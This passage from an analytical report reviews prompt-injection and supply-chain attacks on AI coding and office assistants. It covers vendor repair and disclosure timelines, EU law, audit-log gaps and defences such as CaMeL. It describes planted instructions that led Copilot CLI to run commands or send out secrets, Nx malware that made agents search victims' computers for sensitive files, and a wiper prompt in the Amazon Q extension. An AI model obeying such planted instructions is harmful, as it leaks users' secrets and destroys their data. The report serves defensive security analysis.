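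Anthropic needed at most 15 days and OpenAI at most 72. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as a single line that compares the downloaded code with the approved version. Testing that line in a real product takes longer than writing it, but the difficulty of the repair can't easily explain why one company finished within about two weeks and another had no fix to show after at least 11 weeks.

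Anthropic was the fastest to repair the flaw but told users less than OpenAI did. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reviewed the nine release notes for version 2.1.179 and found items on connection drops, scrolling and loading speed, but nothing on the missing check. Users who rely on release notes to judge whether an update is urgent would have had no reason to hurry. A detailed note might have pointed attackers to the same flaw in Codex and Copilot while those products were still vulnerable, but Anthropic could have told users that the release contained an important security fix without saying what it was.

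The Hacker News, as cited by Digital Matters, reported that as of 18 September none of the four companies had published an advisory and the flaw had no CVE. Digital Matters looked again later that month and still found neither. Only AIR and the press warned the general public.

Copilot's users were in the weakest position because GitHub's own documentation misled them. According to Digital Matters, the documentation described add-ons fixed to a particular version as immune to later changes in the source project. A company that carefully followed this advice would have believed it was protected against this kind of substitution.

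Google's decision is easier to defend, because it had moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to a newer product in June and a company can't maintain old software for ever. But retiring a program does not remove it from people's computers, and Digital Matters says that Google is retiring it for most users, not all. Google needs to tell anyone still using it that a known flaw will stay open.

AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem and that the agents need the fix. It also notes that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected, so it has a commercial interest in the issue. But AIR is not the only source for the dates and version numbers. The change to Codex is public, and Digital Matters found no matching change in Copilot's release notes. No later fix for Copilot is known.

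### Reports that GitHub declined

In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI showed that disguised instructions planted by an attacker could make Copilot CLI send out secrets in Autopilot mode. *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証* (三村, 2026) reports that GitHub does not treat this as a vulnerability.

GitHub had earlier declined a report from PromptArmor that an outsider's instructions could make Copilot CLI run commands without the user's approval. It confirmed the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". It said it might make the feature stricter in future but had nothing to announce.

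Part of GitHub's approach is explained by its bug bounty rules, under which a report is not eligible for a reward if it shows only that untrusted content can influence what Copilot writes. This is sensible because every language model has that weakness, and GitHub would otherwise have to pay for many variations on it. A prompt injection may be eligible if it has a concrete effect, such as exposing data from another repository or taking an action without a confirmation the product requires.

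PromptArmor's finding seems to meet that last condition, because the commands ran without approval. GitHub may have refused a reward simply because it already knew of the problem, as bounty programmes commonly exclude known issues. That would be a fair reason not to pay PromptArmor, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the problem is for users. If anything, GitHub would have had more reason to warn them if it already knew.

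Adversa AI's report is harder to judge under the same rules. A user who chooses a more autonomous mode has agreed to fewer confirmations, so GitHub could argue that the agent did not bypass anything. But most people who turn on such a mode presumably want fewer interruptions and have not agreed to let an attacker steal their passwords. GitHub could decide that the report does not describe a bug and still explain this risk where users turn the mode on.

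Vendors closed other reports on the same grounds, that the product was working as designed. Microsoft and GitHub cited workspace trust in two other cases, and Slack first said its search behaviour was intended. A report closed this way usually leads to no fix, CVE or advisory, so users hear about the risk only if the researcher publishes.

A vendor can also leave a report unanswered. Zorz wrote on 29 October that Forever Security had heard nothing from OpenAI since reporting the flaw in Codex's browser on 27 July, 94 days earlier. OpenAI's comments to The Register suggest that it had read the report, but Forever could not have known this when it decided whether to publish. Such a long silence makes researchers more likely to publish before a fix.

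### How often repairs fail

Vendors had fixed nine of the ten retrofit cases compared in the previous section, but at least two of the fixes were incomplete. Researchers found a way around pgAdmin's first fix within 42 days. Microsoft disclosed a way around VS Code's protection of sensitive files 61 days after the protection reached ordinary users.

Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability fully. Two in nine is a higher rate, but the difference could easily be luck. If fixes for AI assistants failed at the 7% rate, and independently of each other, the chance of at least two failures in nine would be about 13%. Researchers may also have examined these fixes more closely than most, because AI assistants are a popular target. The true number of failures could be higher, though, because a fix that blocks one way for data to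 leave may have a gap that nobody has looked for yet.

The second pgAdmin flaw got its own CVE. Without one, a scanner would have kept treating version 9.16 as safe.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, now sets deadlines for some of these notices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where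 necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. These duties also apply to products that were already on the market.

Active exploitation means there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not count, so a vendor that knows only of a demonstration has no duty to report under this rule, however serious the flaw is and however long it stays open. The law would not have required GitHub to tell Copilot's users about Plugin4Shell based on AIR's research alone.

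The rule could still matter for reports that a vendor has closed as intended behaviour. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the definition doesn't depend on the vendor's threat model. If attackers began to use a flaw that Microsoft or GitHub had declined to fix, the company might have to report it within a day and warn its users. Nobody seems to have tested this reading yet.

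The Act's coverage of hosted assistants is also uncertain. It covers remote services that the manufacturer provides and a product needs to perform one of its functions, so it probably covers an editor plug-in together with the service behind it. It generally doesn't cover a website that people use only through a browser, so the duties that apply to Copilot could differ between VS Code and GitHub's website. The Act also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and sets lighter rules for organisations that support open-source projects, so few obligations may apply to pgAdmin.

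Most of the Act's other requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. Once a security update is available, they will also have to publish information about each vulnerability it fixes, including its severity and the products affected. In justified cases, they may postpone publication until users have had a chance to install the update. For products the Act covers, a vendor that fixed a security flaw without mentioning it, as happened in Claude Code 2.1.179, would then have to disclose the flaw publicly unless it could justify a delay.

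## Have attackers used these weaknesses?

Almost everything described so far was a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on real users. This includes the editor flaws in IDEsaster, GhostApproval and EMBRACE, the flaws in pgAdmin, Slack AI, GitLab Duo, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's products, and Meged's attacks on agents in build systems. There is no publicly known, confirmed case of a stranger's planted text making a retrofitted assistant harm a real user.

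Attackers have carried out at least three attacks that involved AI agents on developers' computers or in build systems. All three were supply chain attacks.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | The agent's role | Was the agent a retrofit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer extension, July 2025 | Token stolen from AWS's build system | Meant to delete users' data, but never received the instructions | Borderline: the extension was, but it tried to start a separate command-line agent |
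| Nx packages, August 2025 | Publishing token stolen through a faulty GitHub workflow | Searched victims' computers for files to steal | No: the agents were command-line tools |
| Cline release, February 2026 | Publishing token exposed through an AI workflow | Part of the workflow that exposed the token | No: Cline had set up the workflow itself |

### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer has been the target of both demonstrated attacks and a real one. The file-writing flaw in GhostApproval and the prompt injections that Johann Rehberger published in August 2025 were demonstrations. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) notes that Rehberger's attacks needed an open chat session and a malicious file.

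The real attack came a month earlier, when an outsider got destructive instructions for an AI agent into an official release of the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, which users had installed more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

The attacker got in through CodeBuild, an AWS service that compiles and tests code automatically. CodeBuild could run the code in a pull request before anyone had reviewed it. In a bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS (2025) explains that this code could copy the project's GitHub access token from the build system's memory. The token had more permissions than it should have, so the attacker could use it to change the extension's code directly.

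Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the changes to 13 July 2025. The attacker stored the instructions outside the main code and altered the packaging script to fetch them only when AWS built a version for release, so test builds looked normal. AWS's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July. AWS removed the change the next day and released version 1.85.0 on 19 July, about 31 hours after the compromised version.

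The attacker's code ran when the extension started. It was supposed to launch Amazon Q's command-line agent with approval prompts turned off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error prevented the code from reaching the agent, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). The attacker said the error was deliberate and that the aim was to see whether AWS would admit to poor security.

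AWS did not tell the public until the evening of 23 July, almost five days after it released the clean version. By then 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* had been out for about 11 hours. The Information reported that AWS's spokespeople would not explain on the record why the company had waited.

In its first bulletin, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a code change and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". It revised the bulletin two days later. The current version, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), acknowledges that the malicious code reached customers as part of the extension. AWS maintains that the syntax error stopped the code from changing any services or customer environments.

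The Stack quotes two people who doubted that AWS could be so sure. Corey Quinn, an AWS expert, pointed out that the agent would have recorded its deletions only on the customer's own computer, where AWS could not see them. But AWS's claim depends on the code, not on customer reports. Every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same error, so the code should have failed everywhere.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, asked what else the attacker had done with the stolen access. AWS named two affected projects, the toolkit that contains the extension and a software kit for .NET, but did not publish the pull request used to steal the token. The Stack also reported that AWS appeared to be deleting public traces of the attacker's activity. Outsiders therefore have to rely on AWS's account of how far the break-in went.

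AWS replaced the stolen credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to remove any copies they still had. It also made it harder for a build to read tokens from memory, but warned that code in a build can still reach anything the build system can. It therefore advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. A filter that lets only trusted users start a build is one way to prevent this.

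Six months later, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed faulty webhook filters in four of AWS's own projects. An outsider could have obtained an account number that the filter accepted and then gained administrative control of the project. Researchers found this weakness, and Wiz's *CodeBreach* compares it to the one behind the Amazon Q attack.

### Nx and Cline

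The malicious code in the Nx attack worked, unlike the code in the attack on Amazon Q. Nx is a popular tool for building software projects, and developers download it from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on 26 August 2025 and that they stayed online for just over five hours.

The malware collected passwords and tokens and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. It also looked for the command-line agents of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and ran any it found with approval prompts turned off, instructing them to search the computer for sensitive files.

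Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that the agents added little to the attack. About half of the victims had at least one installed, and only 5% had Amazon Q. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. The agents helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. The files they found contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000.

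The malware was already running with the user's permissions and could instruct the agents directly, so the attacker did not need indirect prompt injection. Even a model that never followed instructions found in outside content could have followed the malware's. Gemini's folder restriction, however, worked regardless of who had written the request.

The attacker did serious damage by ordinary means, using stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. In a later break-in that began with the Nx malware, intruders went from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud systems in less than 72 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* reports that they also stole data and caused damage in those systems.

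The Cline attack is the closest of the three to the researchers' demonstrations on code hosts. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish a false update to Cline's command-line agent. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) explains that the agent's code was unchanged, but that installing the update also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI assistant. Cline withdrew the update after about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

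isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the token to a vulnerable workflow in which an AI agent sorted incoming issues. Cline had already removed the workflow, but had not cancelled the token. An agent that processed strangers' text had thus exposed a password for publishing software, the danger that GMO Flatt Security and Meged described in similar workflows. Cline's add-ons for VS Code and JetBrains editors were not affected.

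### What the exploitation catalogue can show

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It adds a CVE once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues found that when CISA added a CVE within 90 days of the CVE's publication, it typically did so within 2 to 5 days.

OpenCVE (2026) shows that pgAdmin's first AI flaw was not in the catalogue on 19 June 2026, but this means little because the project had disclosed the flaw only the day before. There is no known listing for the Amazon Q attack or any of the Copilot flaws. Microsoft rated some of the Copilot flaws "more likely" or "less likely" to be exploited, but those ratings are forecasts and don't record actual attacks.

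The catalogue also can't include a flaw that has no CVE. No CVE is known for the Slack AI, GitLab Duo or CamoLeak flaws, so they would be missing even if attackers had used them widely.

The exploitation field in CISA's assessment of the Amazon Q CVE can mislead. A copy of the record published by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL (2025), lists exploitation as "none" on 30 July 2025. Five days earlier, AWS had confirmed that an attacker stole the token and had assigned this CVE to the theft. The label is reasonable for customers, since the malicious code failed on their computers, but wrong for AWS.

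In a more harmful attack on 18 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, another VS Code extension. The malware could steal passwords and tokens, but no AI assistant is known to have been involved. Corgea reports that CISA added the Nx Console compromise to the catalogue nine days later, so CISA is willing to list compromised extensions. If it left out the Amazon Q compromise, the reason may be that the code did no known damage to users.

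### Few attacks, or few traces?

The short list of attacks could mean that attackers have rarely used these weaknesses, or that victims rarely notice when they do.

Such attacks are probably rare. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can reach thousands of developers within hours, while one who plants text in an issue has to wait for a user to ask an assistant about it, and even then the model may not follow the instructions. The Nx attacker had the agents' full permissions and still got little from them. Vendors had also fixed many of the flaws before researchers published the details, although a capable attacker could have found the flaws independently.

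The known cases are the kind people are most likely to discover. A supply chain attack changes a public package, which anyone can compare with the previous version. Data theft through an assistant may leave much less evidence. In CamoLeak, the data went out through GitHub's own image service, and Slack AI did not cite the malicious message that had influenced its answer.

Victims can miss even conspicuous attacks. The Nx attacker posted stolen secrets publicly, yet most of the more than 50 major affected organisations that Wiz contacted had not known about the attack. The Nx Console attacker was active in the project's GitHub account for days before publishing the malicious version. Hsu writes in *Postmortem* that the signs were in the audit log, a record of who did what, but nobody was monitoring it. A maintainer discovered the attack only because of a routine email about the new version.

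The number of victims is also unclear. Microsoft's marketplace recorded 28 installations of the malicious version of Nx Console, but the project's own data showed about 6,000 activations. The installation count may have left out automatic updates, and one user can activate an extension several times.

The number of attacks that could have gone unnoticed depends on how likely each one is to become public. If each attack independently has a probability *d* of becoming public, the chance that *N* attacks all stay hidden is (1 − *d*)^*N*. This chance stays above 5% for up to 28 attacks if *d* is 10%, and for almost 300 if *d* is 1%. Nobody knows the real value of *d*. The lack of confirmed cases is good evidence against thousands of successful attacks, but poor evidence against a few dozen.

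### Gaps in the logs

The chance of discovering an attack depends partly on whether the product records what its assistant does. Microsoft 365 Copilot did not always do so. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log should show that Copilot opened it. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that the log could omit this if Copilot's answer did not link to the file.

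A dishonest employee could have used the gap to read files without leaving a record, but the gap could also occur by accident. Korman found it while testing a product that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* adds that Bargury had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed a server-side fix on 17 August 2025. It assigned no CVE and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Microsoft reasoned that customers had nothing to install, but a company that had used the log to investigate a suspected theft might have needed to look again, because a missing entry did not prove that nobody had opened the file through Copilot. Pistachio sells security products, but its complaint is fair because the fix could not repair the old logs.

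Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports another gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent builder, which did not log four kinds of administrative change in August and September 2025. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and turned off the recording of its conversations without either change appearing in the log.

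Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but in November Datadog found that two of the four changes were again not logged reliably. Microsoft's engineers later said they could not reproduce the problem, but it remained a week after that, when Datadog published its findings on 10 March 2026.

Both gaps were in Microsoft's office and agent-building products. There seem to be no comparable public tests of the logs in code editors, Slack or GitLab. When a vendor says it has no evidence that anyone exploited a flaw, as Slack did in 2024, customers usually can't tell how much of an attack its logs would have shown.

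## What does the record say about readiness to deploy agents?

Because an attack may not appear in the logs, safety depends heavily on what vendors and employers do beforehand. The vendor decides what its assistant can do after the model has followed an attacker's instructions. An employer that enables the assistant can't change its design, but can often decide which data and systems it can access.

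### Five tests for vendors

The cases in this record suggest five tests of whether a vendor is ready to ship an agent. The table gives one failure and one pass for each.

| Test | Failure | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model includes the host tool's older features | Microsoft let Copilot edit the VS Code settings that restricted it | Microsoft turns agents off in folders the user has not trusted |
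| Software outside the model enforces the limits | GitHub relied partly on the model to refuse harmful requests in GitLost | pgAdmin's second repair makes PostgreSQL reject extra commands |
| Researchers can report attacks that depend on the model's behaviour | GitHub declined a report that Copilot CLI could run commands without approval | AWS acknowledged Wiz's GhostApproval report within a day and later fixed the flaw |
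| The vendor looks for variants after a fix | Microsoft closed EchoLeak's route through Teams but left a similar one through Bing | pgAdmin fixed a related quoting mistake in its Import/Export tool |
| The vendor can quickly turn off a feature or withdraw a release | Anthropic archived its PostgreSQL connector, but people kept downloading the faulty package | AWS replaced the compromised Amazon Q extension in about 31 hours |

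Microsoft and AWS show why it is hard to grade whole companies. Microsoft both failed and passed the test on older features, and AWS replaced the bad extension quickly but took almost five more days to tell the public. The tests were drawn from the same cases they are used to sort, so they can't prove that a vendor that passes will have fewer flaws.

A customer can apply some of the tests before buying by asking which attacks the vendor considers out of scope once a user has trusted a folder, and which component enforces each limit. If the model enforces a limit, that limit is only an instruction, which the model may not follow. Quick withdrawals and checks for variants of a flaw are harder to judge in advance, though old release notes give some idea.

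Vendors may find the reporting test awkward because a model can behave differently each time, while security teams are used to bugs they can reproduce. Professional Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute have suggested principles for programmes that accept reports of ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The principles build on the NCSC's existing advice on ordinary vulnerabilities, so a vendor should be able to extend the process it already has. GitHub's rule that a prompt injection needs a concrete effect is a reasonable filter for such a process if GitHub applies it consistently.

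### What employers can control

An employer first needs to know which assistants are active. Someone must choose to install a purpose-built tool, but a retrofitted assistant can arrive in an update to software the company approved years ago, as pgAdmin's did. What an assistant can access can also change later, as when Slack AI began using uploaded files on the same day PromptArmor reported its flaw.

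A list of agents made once will go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a registry of approved agents. Organisations should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it.

Readiness also depends on what access each assistant inherits from its user. Developers often have more access than other staff, and *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* warns that a compromised assistant could move from a developer's computer to production systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security advice, adds in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let agents act without approval. Such an agent can use the developer's full permissions with very little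 supervision.

The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

A separate account with few privileges would limit the damage an agent could do and let investigators tell its actions from a person's. But a retrofitted assistant often works inside the user's own session, which makes a separate account hard to set up. GitLab Duo's chat agents and pgAdmin's assistant use the logged-in user's access, and an employer can't give them their own identity unless the vendor supports it.

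The employer can give the person a second account instead. For example, a developer could explore data through a read-only database role, or review strangers' contributions from a GitHub account that can't see private projects. This takes some setup time, and the protection fails whenever someone forgets to switch accounts.

Fast updates also matter, and employers can easily block them by accident. Amazon Q's fix installed automatically unless the customer's network blocked it. An employer that watched only for CVEs would have missed Plugin4Shell, so someone should also read the release notes.

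Default settings need a similar check, since vendors often choose them for convenience. Supabase leaves its connector's read-only mode off until the customer turns it on, and Slack previews links from apps unless a developer disables the previews.

An administrator can easily test a log by asking the assistant to open a particular file and then checking whether the log records the access. Zack Korman found the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log in much this way. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs.

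### What surveys show

Surveys show more about how many people use assistants than about how employers control them. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* puts weekly use at roughly 75% and the productivity gain at about 10%. Weekly use is a loose measure of exposure because it includes both people who ask an occasional question and people who run an agent all day.

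University researchers Kholoosi, Le and Babar surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries between March and May 2025 for *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey covered AI tools that help find, assess, repair and report vulnerabilities, which only partly overlap with coding assistants. Of those who used such tools, 69% were satisfied. Many worried about false alarms, missing context and whether they could trust the results.

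The practitioners generally applied human review and company rules to the tools' output before acting on it. This is encouraging, but it mainly protects against wrong answers. An assistant can leak a password while giving a correct answer, and a reviewer who reads only the answer will not notice.

The survey also can't show what share of employers restrict their assistants' permissions or check their logs. Its 60 participants were not a random sample, since Kholoosi and colleagues recruited them through a freelancing site and accepted only people with its verification badges. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on a figure of 69%. The participants also answered before most of the flaws in this record became public.

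### Removing one of the three conditions

A vendor or employer can prevent data theft by removing any one of Willison's three conditions, but each has a different cost:

- An assistant without private data has little to steal. It can still work on public code or invented test data, but it can't answer questions about the company's own systems.
- An assistant that never reads untrusted content is hard for outsiders to mislead. It also can't read strangers' issues, support tickets or most web pages, and many people bought it to do exactly that.
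- An assistant with no way to send information out can read both private and untrusted material. But it can't install packages or look up documentation online, and people must post its replies themselves.

The last option is often the least burdensome for developers, because they can prepare the packages and documents in advance. Under the NCSC guidance described in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organisation would block network access by default and allow only the connections the agent needs. If it can't list them all beforehand, a proxy can hold unusual requests until a person approves them.

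The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access. The strictest level requires a model that runs locally, because an agent that uses a remote model needs a connection to it. At the levels in between, data can still leak through an approved site that forwards it elsewhere, as happened with GitHub's image proxy in CamoLeak and a Teams service in EchoLeak.

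A closed network doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or damaging code. To guard against that, the organisation needs to limit what the agent can change or give it a disposable copy of the project to work on.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Passwords and tokens deserve their own safeguards because an attacker who steals one can keep using it after the agent has stopped. The NCSC suggests short-lived credentials and a proxy that adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the credentials.

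Having a proxy add the credential to requests would have prevented the token theft in RoguePilot if the token had not been in a file Copilot could read. But a misled agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy while its session lasts, and the proxy will add a valid credential to them, so the credential also needs narrow permissions. Someone also has to run the proxy and support every service the agent uses, which is a lot of work for a small company.

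### Separating reading from acting

A more ambitious design separates the part that reads untrusted text from the part that chooses actions. One such system is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. David C calls their 2025 paper one of the first major publications on this approach.

Suppose that a user asks for a summary of a stranger's GitHub issue. CaMeL would handle it roughly as follows:

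1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the issue, summarise it, show the summary.

2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the issue.

3. Another model reads the issue and returns a summary. It has no tools, so planted instructions can't make it contact a website or open a file.

4. The software keeps track of which data came from where, and checks this against its rules before every tool call.

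A stranger could still make the summary false, but could not add a step to the program. Parameterised queries give databases a similar protection against added commands.

The design works less well when the right steps depend on what the stranger wrote. If the user asks the agent to fix whatever bug the issue describes, nobody can write the full program until something reads the issue. The same is true when a user asks an assistant to follow a project's setup instructions, as in GhostApproval. The system must then let untrusted text influence the plan, ask the user, or refuse.

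Retrofitting takes extra work because a vendor would have to label data from every part of the host tool and write rules for every action, including old features such as link previews and automatic downloads. If the vendor missed one of these features, data could leave without a tool call for the software to check.

### How well the defences work

Maloyan and Namiot collected results for several kinds of defence. Their baseline comes from AIShellJack, a test of coding editors with 314 planted instructions. Attack success rates ranged from 41%, for attempts to gain lasting access, to 84%, for data theft.

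| Defence | Reported result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Six systems that detect attacks | Attack success below 12% at first, then 78% to 93% | The higher rates are for attackers who adapted to each system |
| Training Claude 3.7 to resist injections | 88% blocked | Anthropic's own test of an older model |
| StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to separate instructions from data | Attack success of 2% or lower | Attackers who adapt may do better |
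| A language model that screens text for injections | Attack success below 1% | Little testing against attackers who adapt |
| Several agents that check one another | All 55 attack types stopped | The test covered a fixed set of attacks |
| CaMeL | Provable security on 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark | Counts tasks, not attacks |

CaMeL's 77% isn't comparable to the score of a filter that blocks 99% of attacks. The 77% is the share of AgentDojo tasks for which CaMeL could provide a guarantee that holds however an attack is worded, while a filter's score depends on which attacks the testers tried. An unprotected agent would probably have failed some of the remaining 23% too, so that figure overstates how many tasks fail because of the protection. AgentDojo's tasks involve areas such as email, banking and travel, and the share could be quite different for programming.

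Even a low success rate may not be low enough when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. If a model blocked 88% of attempts, six would be enough. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could need fewer.

David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them. This should help with hosted services and company-specific agents, but less with a popular editor plug-in, since an attacker can practise on their own copy and leave nothing in the victim's logs.

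Filters and training are still worth having because they are easy to add to a finished product, reduce the number of successful attacks, and can cover tasks that CaMeL can't. But a filter's good score is not a sound reason to give an agent more access. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

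### What the official guidance recommends

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies think current tests are too immature to validate an agent's security reliably. Until the tests improve, they want organisations to prioritise containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

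Some of their detailed advice closely matches faults in this record. They say agents must not be able to change their own privileges, which Copilot could do in VS Code, and that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They also warn against checking permissions only at startup.

The NCSC's own summary of the guidance words the basic test more strictly. According to DIGIT, an agent is not ready to deploy if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. A person must also be accountable for the decision to deploy it and for the access it gets.

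Taken literally, the joint guidance's limit to non-sensitive tasks would rule out much of what coding agents do at work, because many companies treat their source code as confidential and developers' computers usually hold passwords. Yet the UK government publishes *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, to guide its own developers on coding assistants. This is compatible with the joint guidance if the assistant only suggests code. An employer following the joint guidance would have to leave many agent features off, or run them somewhere that holds no secrets.

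The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is easier to apply because the controls depend on how much autonomy the agent has. It followed several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox. It suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people can intervene, before letting agents work overnight.

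They should also be able to halt an agent at once. Copilot Cowork showed that a stop button alone may not be enough, so they may need to stop the program and cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

Both sets of guidance recommend human approval for high-risk actions, but the people in Anthropic's test missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Limiting approval prompts to rare, serious actions should reduce fatigue, but approval should not be the main protection.

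The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing much of its guidance on agents. In February, it launched a programme of agent standards (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.

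NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. It lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. The disputes over workspace trust are largely about these responsibilities, since vendors and researchers disagree over what the user has agreed to.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The US agencies use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI systems. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker directed, so an assistant that obeyed planted instructions would not count. An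 employer could still use the steps on preserving evidence, shutting agents down and informing those affected, but would need a definition that also covers prompt injection.

OWASP puts prompt injection first in its list of risks to applications built on language models. The joint guidance cautions that such lists focus on the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. It also refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agentic applications.

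### The case for deploying agents now

A defender of these products could argue that a long list of repaired flaws is a reason for confidence because it shows a security process at work. Researchers found flaws, and vendors had fixed nine of the ten retrofit cases compared earlier. There is no confirmed case of a stranger's planted text harming a real user through a retrofitted assistant. The defender could add that a product with no published flaws may be one that nobody has tested.

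The AWS and pgAdmin cases support this view, since both published their mistakes and their customers are better off as a result. But the process works only when vendors accept a report, so it did not help users when GitHub or Microsoft classed a behaviour as known or intended. Fixes also tend to close only one attack route at a time.

Refusing assistants has drawbacks too, most obviously lost productivity, though estimates of the loss vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine gives a figure of 10% for productivity in general, and cites Anthropic as saying that AI can speed up some tasks by up to 80%. A ban may also lead employees to use assistants privately, where the employer has no logs and no control over settings.

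Manually written software isn't safe either. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that in March 2026 the head of the NCSC called replacing this "consistently vulnerable" software a huge opportunity. The NCSC's Dave Chismon wrote that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations, but could greatly increase experienced developers' output. Both were discussing the quality of AI-written code, which doesn't settle how much access an agent should have, because an assistant that writes excellent code could still leak a password.

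Whether an assistant is worth deploying depends partly on how much it raises the chance of a serious breach, and nobody can estimate that chance well while so many attacks could go unnoticed. As a rough example, if a team of 50 developers becomes 10% more productive, it gains about five developers' work a year. If a serious breach would cost as much as 100 years of one developer's work, the assistant is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of such a breach by less than five percentage points.

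Employers can reduce the risk and still keep some of the benefit. An agent that works on a disposable copy of a public project, with no passwords or network access, gives an attacker almost nothing to steal and no easy way to send it out. The case for deploying that agent is strong, but it is much weaker for one that reads strangers' messages while using an administrator's account.
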